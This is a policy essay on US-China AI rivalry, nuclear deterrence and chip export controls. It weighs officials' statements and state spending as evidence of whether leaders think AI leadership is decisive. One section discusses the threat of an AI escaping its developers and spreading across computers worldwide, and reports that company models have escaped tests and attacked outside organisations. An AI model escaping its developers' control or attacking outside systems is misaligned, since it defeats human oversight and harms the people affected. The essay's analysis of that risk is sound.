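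Foreign pressure contributed to the Soviet collapse through the arms race, but Soviet officials, voters and soldiers made the decisions that mattered, so Gorbachev had nobody abroad to threaten. His arsenal did give foreigners a reason to want the country to hold together. The American government worried about who would end up with the warheads, and in August 1991 President George H. W. Bush warned Ukrainians against "suicidal nationalism". Four months later, more than 90 percent of Ukrainian voters chose independence.

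Other nuclear states have come through pressure with different results.

| State | Pressure | Territory | Regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1989–91 | Economic decline, independence movements, a divided elite | Lost 14 of its 15 republics | Fell |
| South Africa, 1989–94 | Sanctions, revolt at home | Kept | Gave way to majority rule, after dismantling its six bombs |
| Pakistan, 1999 | Dispute between the prime minister and the army | Kept | Fell to a military coup |
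| Russia, since 2014 | Sanctions, war, a mutiny in 2023 | Kept, apart from a temporary loss in Kursk | Survived |
| North Korea, since 2006 | Sanctions, isolation | Kept | Survived |

South Africa's white leaders chose to give up both their bombs and their monopoly on power, so their case shows only that a small arsenal did not make sanctions and unrest easier to bear. The June 2023 mutiny in Russia is closer to what an insecure leader fears. The mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin sent a column of troops towards Moscow, and Putin ended the march with a negotiated deal. Russia's nuclear forces played no visible part.

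North Korea's rulers have held on by sealing the country off, rewarding the elite and punishing disloyalty. Gorbachev had relaxed censorship and was reluctant to use force. These choices, much more than the two countries' arsenals, explain why the Soviet regime collapsed and North Korea's survived. Foreign AI could weaken a government's control over information, but AI at home could also strengthen its police. A state does not need the world's best model to recognise faces or read messages, so falling behind would not necessarily make a regime less able to watch its own people.

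Elite loyalty may be more vulnerable. Marshal Ogarkov's doubts about Soviet computers came from the top of the armed forces, and officials who conclude that their system cannot compete may stop defending it. Fearon's argument will do little to reassure a leader who fears losing officials' loyalty, as many in Beijing fear political subversion. Attacking a rival's data centres might not help either, since it would not repair the economy or restore those officials' confidence in the system.

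### When there may be nobody to deter

Everything so far assumes that a government controls the AI its country builds. Hendrycks and colleagues also fear that it might not, and a secure second strike does not remove that fear. A state deters an opponent by threatening something the opponent values and can keep by behaving well. An AI that had escaped its developers might run on thousands of computers in many countries, including the victim's own, and might value nothing that a missile could destroy. Bombing the country that built it would mostly kill people who were also the AI's victims.

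The victim could try to deter the builder beforehand. China, for example, might announce that it would treat any catastrophe caused by an American AI as an American attack. But an escaped AI would harm Americans too, so leaders who expected one would already have reason to stop. Those who carry on do so because they think a catastrophe is very unlikely. If they put the chance at one in a thousand and the harm at 100, their expected loss is 0.1. Nuclear retaliation as bad as the catastrophe would raise that loss only to 0.2, which is unlikely to change their minds.

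A nuclear threat could in principle deter an AI that wanted to survive and depended on data centres, because a nuclear war might destroy the data centres. The state making the threat would have to be willing to destroy itself as well, and it would need to know that the AI understood and believed the threat.

Experts disagree about how likely people are to lose control of AI. Wang, who co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* and is now Meta's chief AI officer, has warned that people could lose control of systems that improve themselves, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Mueller thinks an AI is unlikely to take over military forces and start wars in the near term, and that this can be avoided. Fearon says he has no considered view, so his reassurance about AGI does not cover this risk. TechRadar notes that American companies' models have already escaped from tests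 and attacked outside organisations. Those companies could still be identified and held responsible, so the incidents were very different from the case Hendrycks and colleagues describe.

This fear gives a government a reason to sabotage a rival's program, however many of its own warheads would survive an attack. But if that government is racing too, its own AI might also escape, and a successful attack on the rival would leave that danger in place. Mutual limits would cover both programs. CISS, a security institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing, says that China and the United States share a responsibility for reducing AI risks, and warns that AI is making sophisticated cyberattacks easier at a time of deep mistrust between the great powers.

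That mistrust could turn a loss of control over an AI system into a nuclear crisis. If an escaped American system shut down China's power grid, officers in Beijing would see an attack from American servers. Washington would deny ordering the attack, but Beijing could not rely on that denial because Washington would also deny an attack it had ordered.

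## Do American leaders act as if AI leadership were decisive?

Beijing would have trouble believing an American denial after an AI accident, and it has similar trouble judging whether American speeches about the AI race are sincere. A president who says the country must win may believe that the winner's lead would be permanent, or he may just want voters to accept new power lines.

A leader's words and actions are evidence of a belief only if people without that belief would be less likely to say or do the same things. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a president believes AI leadership would be decisive. Perhaps 95 percent of presidents who believed this would give a speech about winning the AI race, but so would 80 percent of those who didn't. Hearing the speech should raise the observer's estimate only to 54 percent. If the president instead spent a wartime share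 of national income on a government AI project, which perhaps 40 percent of believers and 5 percent of non-believers would do, the estimate should rise to 89 percent.

A government that believed AI leadership would be decisive might spend heavily, accept economic losses, keep the work secret, protect it with soldiers, or block its own companies from profitable business. Each of these can have other motives. Military budgets reward contractors, and a ban on selling chips to China may please voters who care nothing about AI. Restrictions on companies are the hardest to interpret, because a government that held this belief would stop them from supplying its rival but might refuse to slow them down for safety.

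### What officials have said

The most explicit call for a race came from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. In November 2024 it asked Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, which it defined as systems at least as good as people in all cognitive domains. MeriTalk reports this was the first of its 32 recommendations. The Obsolete Newsletter, written by a freelance journalist, called the commission's evidence threadbare. The commissioners had no budget of their own, and Congress did not fund the program in the following year.

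President Trump's foreword to the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) called "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national security imperative. But the plan's opening lines, quoted by Asia Times, predict that whoever has the largest AI "ecosystem" will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. This describes a contest for customers, in which the runner-up still benefits. The plan also compares AI to the space race, which the Soviet Union lost without being conquered.

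Trump's November 2025 order creating the Genesis Mission, a Department of Energy program to use AI in science, compared the task in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project. The order directs the department to connect its supercomputers and scientific data and to work with private companies, but it does not set up a government laboratory to build AGI.

The National Security Strategy of November 2025 went furthest in one respect, by listing among America's "core, vital national interests" that American technology and standards, particularly in AI, biotechnology and quantum computing, should lead the world. This does not imply that the United States would use nuclear weapons to protect its lead in AI, even though under its 2018 nuclear policy it might use them to defend vital interests. The same list includes restoring Europe's confidence in its own civilisation, and no president would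 use nuclear weapons for that. The strategy uses "vital" much more loosely than the commission of 2000, which ranked a lead in strategic technologies one level lower.

On 13 September 2026, a reporter at Trump's Irish golf course asked him whether the AI industry should slow down. Trump said that the United States was ahead of China and should stay ahead, and that "whoever wins AI wins". Common Dreams (2026), in an opinion article critical of Trump, also reports that Vice President Vance described the companies' requests for regulation as a Trojan horse. Vance had earlier told a summit in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, according to Global Government Forum's *US federal government launches action plan to 'win AI race'*.

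David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, said the United States had to win the AI race to remain the leading economic and military power. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes him as saying that victory means the world runs on American technology "rather than China's". Another White House adviser, Sriram Krishnan, called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction and said events had effectively proved it wrong.

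None of these officials said that losing the race would end the United States or proposed using nuclear weapons to protect an AI program. Talk of survival came mostly from outside the government. Aschenbrenner, for example, wrote that the free world's "very survival" was at stake.

### Selling chips to the rival

Chip policy is better evidence than speeches because it costs American companies money. Weeks before the Biden administration barred the sale of the most advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said the United States should seek "as large of a lead as possible" in such technologies, instead of staying a couple of generations ahead. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* attributes the controls to a belief among strategic planners that the first country to reach AGI would begin a "hundred-year dynasty". Transformer traces the same belief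 to officials who grew more worried about AGI after ChatGPT's release.

Because of the chip controls, Nvidia lost sales, allies had to restrain their own companies, and China restricted exports of gallium and germanium, two metals that chipmakers use. But the official reason for the controls was limited to China's weapons, military modernisation and surveillance. A government might restrict chips on those grounds without expecting the AI race to have a permanent winner.

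Trump's export policy changed direction several times. In April 2025 his administration stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a weaker chip designed to comply with Biden's rules. It reversed that decision in July, after China had restricted supplies of rare earths, the metals used in magnets for cars and missiles. In November it suspended for one year a rule that extended its export blacklist to subsidiaries of the companies on it, and China suspended new rare-earth controls in return. If the administration had thought chips would decide the country's fate, it might have accepted more economic harm before trading away controls.

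In December 2025 Trump allowed sales of the H200, a much stronger chip, in exchange for 25 percent of the revenue. Under a January 2026 rule, the Commerce Department began reviewing licence applications case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. By 11 May the department had approved 879,868 H200s and similar AMD chips for companies with Chinese ties, about a quarter of the 3.4 million requested, according to WFTV's *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports*. It allowed Tencent to buy 150,000, although the Pentagon had listed Tencent as a Chinese military company since January 2025. It approved 75,000 of the roughly 950,000 that Alibaba wanted.

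CSIS estimated that leading American training runs used about 100,000 chips when it made its comparison. It argued that China needed only enough chips for one laboratory to keep up. On that view, Tencent's licence alone mattered more than China's national total. American developers have since moved to larger clusters, but a government worried about a single breakthrough would still have had reason to refuse the licence.

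Far fewer chips reached China than the licences allowed. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* reports that buyers had received none by May, and that a Commerce Department official described July's shipments as very few. Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion worth of H200s to China in the three months ending in October, according to Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants*. That would be about 80,000 chips at $30,000 each. Nvidia has since halted shipments, including those the US government had approved.

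The government's 25 percent share of those sales would be $600 million. Suppose officials thought losing the AI race would cost the United States a year's output, about $30 trillion, and that these chips raised China's chance of winning by a tenth of a percentage point. The expected loss would be $30 billion, fifty times the government's share. The administration had other reasons to allow the sales, including the trade truce, so that share does not measure how valuable it thought the chips were to China. But the decision is hard to explain if officials believed both that losing would be catastrophic and that the chips would help China win.

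Sacks defended the sales as consistent with wanting to win, arguing that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for Washington to give China a reason to build its own. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick made a similar argument in July 2025, when he said he wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology. Selling chips is how a country wins if winning means gaining market share, but the argument is much weaker if winning means building AGI first, because a customer that depends on American chips might still build it first.

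The Commerce Department tightened export rules again in November 2026 by requiring licences to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, where Chinese companies could rent computing power. It exempted companies with headquarters in the United States. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that the rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met President Xi in Shenzhen. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington went further.

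The rule followed a scandal over links between Nvidia and Megaspeed, a Singapore company under American investigation for possibly diverting chips to China. Megaspeed has said there is no evidence that it did. The timing suggests that political embarrassment influenced the change at least as much as a new judgment about AGI. Trump said he didn't want to "insult China" before his visit, and that Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips might go on sale there in two or three years, once better ones had replaced them.

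### Private companies, public money and a voluntary accord

The Manhattan Project took about 0.4 percent of American output in its most expensive year, which would be more than $100 billion today. The government has not spent close to that much on a frontier AI program of its own. Transformer reports that the Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. The Pentagon's 2026 request included $13.4 billion for AI and autonomous systems together, much of it for drones. Private companies have spent hundreds of billions on data centres, but they also hope to profit from them, so their spending is weak evidence of what presidents believe.

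Secrecy around AI is even weaker. The Action Plan encouraged companies to release open-weight models, which anyone can download, including engineers in China. A government would be unlikely to encourage this if it expected the next model to confer a decisive strategic advantage. The plan did call for high-security data centres, but these were for the armed forces and intelligence agencies.

The US government has also supported building some AI data centres abroad. During Trump's visit to the Gulf in May 2025, the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced a data-centre campus in the Emirates that OpenAI plans to use. The site is within range of Iranian drones, which hit Amazon's data centres in the country less than a year later. American officials wanted Gulf money and power, and they wanted the Emirates to choose American technology over Chinese. Those aims make sense in a competition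 for customers, but a government that thought its survival depended on AI leadership would be less likely to support building data centres there.

The administration has been more reluctant to restrain companies at home. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down, and the head of OpenAI agreed. Trump answered that critics of AI were part of a "sick conspiracy" that pleased only China. Two weeks later he and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes promises that the government cannot enforce in court: internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee.

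The accord is weak evidence of whether Trump believes AI leadership would be decisive, since a president would avoid binding limits whether he feared losing the race or simply disliked regulating a profitable industry. His government took a somewhat larger role in AI earlier in the year. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, describes a June executive order on AI security and a national security memorandum as a more cautious turn, although both also aimed to speed the adoption of AI. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) stresses that commanders remain accountable for how they use it. Governments normally supervise powerful military technologies this way, whether or not there is a race to own them.

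### Talking to Beijing

Trump and Xi discussed AI guardrails in Beijing in May 2026, and Trump said the subjects included nuclear and biological dangers. At their September meeting in Washington, they agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) reported that, according to the White House, both leaders had accepted "super intelligence" as the name for the technology. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that officials were to meet by November.

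On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States wanted to exchange warnings of serious incidents with China, as well as methods for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him as hoping to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected both countries to keep competing.

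The Shenzhen summit nine days later produced one new commitment. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent says the two leaders agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved, and that competition would not affect this. This goes beyond the 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons. It could make an accidental war less likely, but neither side has described a way to check that the other is complying. According to Head Topics, the two sides had by then agreed only in principle to explore an incident channel. Trump and Xi planned to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

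Sharing test methods with the main rival is odd in a race for permanent supremacy, though Hendrycks and colleagues would say that both sides have reason to fear losing control of their systems. Trump set limits on the cooperation in his Shenzhen speech. Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ* reports that he compared superintelligence to the industrial revolution, acknowledged that it had some bad elements, and rejected any "globalist" regulation that might hold it back. Neither government has given up any computing power through the dialogue so far.

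### Who promoted the race, and who disputes it

Companies helped persuade Washington to think of AI as a race. The publication Transformer traces the idea to 2017, when China released a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. That year, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that regulating facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead.

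Schmidt and Wang, who co-wrote the MAIM proposal, also helped to spread this story. Schmidt chaired a national commission that warned in 2021 that the United States was not sufficiently prepared and called for a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI. After Trump's 2025 inauguration, Wang, whose company had military contracts, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the president that "America Must Win the AI War". Within two months their paper, partly a reply to that story, warned that a bid for sole control of superintelligence would provoke sabotage.

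The companies' interests don't show that the story is false. They also pull in different directions. Anthropic has argued for tighter chip controls, while Nvidia, which sells the chips, has called the controls misguided. Transformer argues that Biden's policy reflected the first view and Trump's the second. Its article draws on research by its author and colleagues, one of whom, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, calls the race for a decisive strategic advantage a "dangerous fiction" that could fulfil itself. (Transformer discloses that its main funder also paid for some of the research groups that influenced Biden's officials.)

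Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official under Biden, and RAND's Jim Mitre argue instead that the United States and China are running several AI races at once, so a country can lead in building models but trail in using them. If so, no single breakthrough settles the outcome, and the harm from losing any one race, *L*, is smaller. Their view is also closer to the Action Plan's description of winning, which emphasizes standards and customers.

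### Different beliefs in different offices

American leaders in different offices seem to have held different beliefs about whether AI leadership is decisive. Biden's White House came closest to acting as though it were. It gave up sales and strained relations with allies to slow China down, but it did not nationalise the AI laboratories or hide their work. Trump's White House has mostly treated AI as a strategic industry to promote and protect, but one it is willing to bargain over in trade talks.

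Trump's cabinet has disagreed about the bargaining. Bessent said that the Treasury, the State Department, the Pentagon and the trade representative had wanted Megaspeed on an export control list for months while the Commerce Department delayed (Associated Press' *Bessent Blames Lutnick's Commerce Department For Not Restricting Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026)). After the new rule came out, he said the restrictions were sufficient. Republicans in Congress have pressed for more restrictions. According to the law firm Mintz (2025), the White House resisted congressional limits on chip sales in 2025. On 1 December 2026, it said that Lutnick would testify to a Senate committee about Nvidia's exports.

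American leaders may be calm because they think they are winning, so they might not stay calm if they were losing. Trump says the United States leads China in AI "by a lot", and Bessent thinks China's chipmakers are probably many years behind. A leader who puts the chance of defeat at 2 percent and *L* at 100, as bad as nuclear war, has an expected loss of only 2. A leader who puts the chance of defeat at 20 percent and *L* at 10 has the same expected loss, so we can't tell from relaxed behaviour how high a leader puts *L*. But if China took the lead and both leaders came to put the chance of defeat at 60 percent, the first leader's expected loss would be 60 and the second's 6.

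The closest thing to a test came in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that surprised many Americans. Sacks said it showed that the race was very competitive and that Trump had been right to cancel Biden's AI rules. No official is known to have proposed attacking DeepSeek's computers. But the shock was mild, since DeepSeek had narrowed the American lead without taking it.

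Foreign governments must plan around these statements without knowing which office will prevail in a crisis. In July 2025, just as Washington released the Action Plan, a Chinese participant at a conference in Shanghai complained that the plan's opening line about global dominance made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety measures.

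## Does China's leadership treat AI as a matter of regime survival?

China's leaders call the Communist Party's hold on power "political security" and treat it as the basis of every other kind of security. If they believed that losing the AI race would cost the Party its power, the harm from losing, *L*, would be very high for them even if nobody could invade China. Losing the race here means that an American company builds AGI before a Chinese one does. An official who worries about AI and the Party may fear that, or may have other dangers in mind, such as foreigners using AI to turn Chinese people against the Party or Washington cutting off the chips China needs.

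### Technology and the Party's security

Xi Jinping introduced the "comprehensive national security concept" (also translated as "holistic") in April 2014. He named eleven fields that the state had to protect, including politics, territory, the armed forces, the economy, culture, and science and technology. Officials have since expanded the list to about twenty, including AI. The idea is that trouble in one field can spread to another. Unemployment or a data leak can become a political problem, so the security services take an interest in both.

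China's government published its first white paper on national security in May 2025. Fan (2025), in *China releases first white paper on national security*, a report in the state newspaper Global Times, gives the official English wording, in which people's security is the "ultimate goal", political security the "fundamental task" and national interests the "guiding principle". In practice, Party rule comes first, even though that wording lists the people first. Officials define political security as the safety of the Party's leadership and the socialist system, and the Party teaches that the Chinese people can't be safe without them.

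Technology matters in this scheme mostly because other things depend on it. In April 2018 a US official signed an order barring American companies from selling parts to ZTE, a telecoms equipment maker and one of China's largest companies. Within weeks ZTE had stopped most of its operations. That May, Xi told Chinese scientists that China could not get core technologies by asking, buying or begging for them.

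The revised Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, also places cybersecurity work under the Party's leadership and the comprehensive security concept, according to the Chinese legal scholar Zhang Linghan. The revision added the law's first article on AI, which supports research and calls for ethical rules and risk monitoring. These provisions mostly govern Chinese companies and regulators, so they are poor evidence of what China would do if a foreign state attacked a laboratory.

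### What Xi has told the Politburo

The Politburo, made up of the Party's two dozen or so most senior officials, has held two study sessions on AI under Xi. At these sessions, an outside expert lectures and Xi gives a speech. The state news agency Xinhua then publishes a summary.

In October 2018, Xi called AI an "important strategic handhold" for gaining the initiative in global competition over science and technology, according to DigiChina's translation (2018). He told his colleagues that AI was already affecting the structure of international politics and economics, and that China had to control the core technologies itself. He also talked at length about schools, hospitals, care for the elderly and city government.

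Xi Jinping sounded more urgent in April 2025. In *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, he asked officials to "face disparities head-on" and win superiority in AI. He wanted them to concentrate on advanced chips and basic software, and to build a complete system that China could control independently. He said AI brought unprecedented opportunities and risks, and called for early warning and emergency response. The newsletter Sinocism interpreted the passage on chips as more bad news for Nvidia in China, which later events confirmed.

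Neither summary mentions AGI, the armed forces or any danger to the Party's rule. Xinhua may have left out sensitive remarks. But as DigiChina points out, one purpose of these sessions is to send signals to lower officials. If Xi had wanted those officials to hurry towards AGI, this would have been an obvious place to tell them.

At a meeting with ministers in January 2026, Xi called AI an "epoch-making technological transformation" and compared it to the industrial revolution and the early internet. According to TechRadar's *Xi Jinping pushes China's AI ambition but warns against idle capacity* (2026), he put it alongside quantum computing and biotechnology, and warned provincial governments against reckless spending on it. A leader who thought that the first country to reach AGI would win permanently would be more likely to single out AI, and less likely to complain about too many data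 centres.

Xi raised AI's standing again in July 2026 by opening the World AI Conference in Shanghai himself. Sylvia Ma (2026), in *Xi Jinping warns against creating 'new historical injustices' in AI era*, interpreted his presence as a push to turn AI from a technology priority into a pillar of China's geopolitical strategy. His speech, as summarised in Xinhua's *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026), called for open-source development and for AI that always stays under human control. He also asked governments to oppose "overstretching" national security in AI, a reference to American export controls. China itself defines national security broadly at home, so this was a complaint about the controls and is weak evidence of how Xi ranks AI.

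### How far AGI has risen in Chinese plans

The two documents that do most to direct Chinese officials' work on AI are the five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 and the "AI Plus" policy, which the State Council, China's cabinet, issued in August 2025. Cowhig (2026), an American translator of Chinese documents, lists six areas in which the policy aims to spread AI: science, industry, consumer goods, public welfare, government and international cooperation. The State Council wants AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70 percent adoption by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030, and it wants China to have an "intelligent society" by 2035.

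These are targets for using AI. A government that expected one laboratory's breakthrough to settle the race would more naturally set a target for the computing power used in a single training run, or for the breakthrough itself.

Some specialists disagree. The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (2025) argues that AI Plus ties the most advanced models to industrial upgrading, and that Beijing treats building such models and spreading AI through the economy as goals that support each other. Qian, in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, quotes Chinese policy language that encourages companies to "explore pathways" towards AGI, though the same passage also promotes several other kinds of AI.

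The disagreement comes partly from the Chinese term *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which can mean either AGI or AI with general uses. According to High Capacity, a newsletter by the researcher Kyle Chan, the Beijing city government's measures to promote it use the term almost interchangeably with ordinary AI, and China's 2017 national AI plan mentions AGI only once, in passing. The newsletter contrasts officials with company founders, who talk about AGI often. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has described it as his company's destination. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that AGI was only a starting point and that the final aim was superintelligence.

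Chan told a US House committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers are pursuing AI as a general-purpose technology rather than AGI. According to American Affairs, perhaps the most influential view in China is that AI is something like electricity. The magazine also describes a group of Chinese experts who doubt that larger language models will lead to AGI and expect more from "embodied" AI, such as robots and self-driving cars that learn from the physical world. The current five-year plan mentions embodied AI.

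CNAS considered four interpretations of Chinese policy to judge whether, and how far, China is pursuing AGI. In August 2026 it concluded that China's approach is a messy and still-developing mix of all four. AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities, but it isn't the "North Star" that it is in Silicon Valley, and might never be. That conclusion is easier to defend than a claim that China is either racing or not racing. The state, companies and scientists want different things, and since most of the laboratories are private, China could come close to AGI without its leaders ever making it the national goal.

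### What the security minister fears

The clearest official link between AI and the Party's survival comes from Chen Yixin, who heads the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. MLex's *China intelligence chief flags AI warfare as key front in tech rivalry* (2026) describes a long article he published in April 2026 in *Qiushi*, the Party's leading theory journal. On 13 September he published another, in a magazine run by the internet regulator. In Cowhig's translation, it opens by calling AI the main field in which countries now compete over technology, and one where the great powers have begun a new strategic contest.

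Chen wrote that hostile forces were using AI-generated text, images and automated accounts to spread political rumours and stir up conflict cheaply. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) quotes his conclusion: "This poses a direct threat to China's political, institutional and ideological security". He also warned that AI was helping foreign spies collect data and hackers find software weaknesses. According to Agence France-Presse (2026), he named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Cyber as serious risks to China's critical infrastructure.

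Chen was much milder about export controls. By China Daily's account, he said that foreign restrictions had hindered innovation and created challenges for the industry, but he didn't describe them as a direct threat to political security. Bloomberg's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026) also reports his concern that countries with an advantage in AI might monopolise standards and build closed systems. So in Chen's article, the danger to the regime comes from what foreigners do with AI inside China. He treats being behind in AI as a handicap, which he wants China to fix by making its own chips.

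Bombing an American data centre would do little about the danger Xi puts first, because the rumours he describes need only cheap models, many of which anyone can download. *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA* (2026), a French commentary on the article, likewise finds that the Party worries mainly about its control of politics. The Party usually responds with censorship, and Xi may be fairly confident in it. CSET's *At the 23rd Collective Study Session* (2025) covers a Politburo session on the internet in November 2025. The translators thought Xi saw AI more as a way to strengthen the Party's control of the internet than as a threat to it.

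Chen's job also explains some of his language. The Ministry of State Security has published warnings about foreigners stealing hybrid seeds and weather data, and about people who talk down the economy. A ministry that finds threats in so many places would probably call AI a threat even if its minister didn't think the Party's survival depended on it. His article is therefore better evidence of which AI dangers he considers most serious than of how serious he considers AI compared with other threats.

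Chen did not mention calls to slow down AI, even though Amodei had made one the day before. Agence France-Presse notes that Chen did not raise the risk that AI might threaten humanity. He also did not express in the article the fear of Hendrycks and colleagues that an American superintelligence could escape its makers' control.

### War with intelligent machines

Chinese military writers describe "intelligentized" war as the third stage of modern war, after mechanized and informatized war. Mechanized forces rely on engines and firepower. Informatized forces network their sensors, commanders and weapons, so that a ship can fire at a target that only a satellite has detected. In intelligentized war, AI processes the information, proposes decisions and controls many of the weapons. China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), are trying to develop all three kinds of capability at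 once.

The idea took hold in China after 2014, when the Pentagon announced plans to stay ahead of its rivals through robotics and autonomy. Elsa Kania, an American specialist on the PLA, argued in *Battlefield Singularity* (2017) that the AI program AlphaGo also strongly impressed Chinese officers when it beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. Some predicted that battles would become too fast for human minds to follow. At the Party congress in 2017, Xi called for faster development of military intelligentization.

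The government was more cautious in its defence white paper of July 2019. It wrote that war was evolving towards informatized warfare and that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon", but admitted that the PLA had not finished mechanizing and still lagged far behind the world's leading armed forces. It listed "technology surprise" and a growing generation gap in technology among the risks to China's military security. That is probably the closest an official Chinese text comes to expressing the fear that a rival's technology could suddenly make China's forces obsolete.

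Much of this writing is about paralysing an enemy without having to destroy all its units. Chinese strategists see an armed force as a system made of smaller systems for reconnaissance, command, strike and supply. For example, instead of destroying all fifty aircraft at an enemy air base, the PLA could jam the data links that tell them where to fly, damage the radar that finds their targets, and hit the headquarters that gives the orders. The aircraft would survive but be of little use. AI adds new targets, because an attacker can also corrupt the data that the enemy's software learns from, or feed it false pictures so that commanders make bad decisions. Some writers go further and treat the commander's mind as the main target.

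On this theory, computing that serves an enemy's headquarters is one of the most valuable targets. If Chinese officers thought the Pentagon depended on American data centres, they would have good military reasons to strike those centres early in a war over Taiwan. They would also tend to see an attack on China's own military computing as the start of an attack on the whole system. They could react in either way without believing that an AI race has only one winner.

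Chinese experts also have many doubts about the concept. Sam Bresnick of CSET reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles for *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024). He found experts who thought the PLA lacked good data, reliable networks and sound ways to test its AI, and who worried that enemies could deceive the systems. China has not fought a major war since 1979, so it has little combat data of its own to train AI on. In July 2025 the PLA's newspaper published an article warning that humanoid robots in battle might kill indiscriminately. He Lei, a retired general and former vice-president of the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences, has called for the United Nations to restrict the use of AI in war.

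The war between the United States and Iran may have weakened the doubters' case. Chen wrote in September, according to Agence France-Presse, that the war had shown AI's central role in military conflict and that the more technologically advanced side now had the advantage on the battlefield.

### Chinese writing on AI and nuclear weapons

When Chinese officials and scholars connect AI to nuclear weapons, they mostly discuss whether China could still retaliate after an attack. In a 2021 position paper on military AI, the Chinese government asked major powers not to seek "absolute military advantage" through AI and warned of damage to strategic balance and stability. Tong Zhao, a scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, has described Chinese experts' fear that American undersea sensors could find China's missile submarines.

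Lora Saalman, a specialist on Chinese nuclear policy, wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 2018 that Chinese experts worry more about noticing a real attack too late to respond than about false alarms. American accounts tend to concentrate on false alarms, like the one that Petrov caught in 1983. China's fear gives it a reason to use AI to speed up its warning system, which could make a false alarm more dangerous. Biden and Xi's agreement to keep humans in control of nuclear use limits this risk, but a human could still act on a false warning from software.

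None of these texts proposes using nuclear weapons to protect an AI program or to stop a rival from building AGI. This is only moderate evidence that nobody in Beijing has considered doing so, because China's no-first-use pledge would make such a proposal hard to publish.

In *Under the Nuclear Shadow* (2025), Fiona Cunningham argues that China has developed precise conventional missiles, cyberattacks and anti-satellite weapons as substitutes for threatening to use nuclear weapons first. This is another reason to expect restraint, because if saboteurs ruined a Chinese training run, Beijing would have several ways to hurt the United States without involving its nuclear forces. These options have their own dangers, particularly if China attacked satellites that also warn of nuclear launches.

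### What Beijing has given up for AI

Speeches cost little, so the test is whether Chinese leaders have paid for a belief that AI is decisive.

In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States, fearing that they might reveal secrets or that Washington might detain them. In January 2026 the commerce ministry said it would review Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI company that had moved from China to Singapore. Such steps deter foreign investors and annoy talented people, but they fit a policy of guarding any strategic industry, since China also restricts exports of rare-earth and battery technology.

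State spending is larger. Bank of America analysts estimated that the Chinese government would invest about 400 billion yuan in AI in 2025. That is about 0.3 percent of China's output, not far below the Manhattan Project's share of American output at its peak. The comparison overstates the Chinese effort, because the Chinese money was spread across many projects and provinces, and some of the resulting data centres stood idle. In July 2025 Xi asked whether every province had to develop AI, computing power and electric cars.

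China's chip policy is the best test of how its leadership treats AI. The Financial Times reported in September 2025 that the internet regulator had told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop ordering an Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market. Two months later, Reuters reported that new data centres that received state money could use only Chinese AI chips. In January 2026, according to Reuters, customs officials were told that Nvidia's H200 was not permitted, although Washington had just approved its sale. Beijing later allowed some purchases, but Chinese companies had gone without chips they badly wanted.

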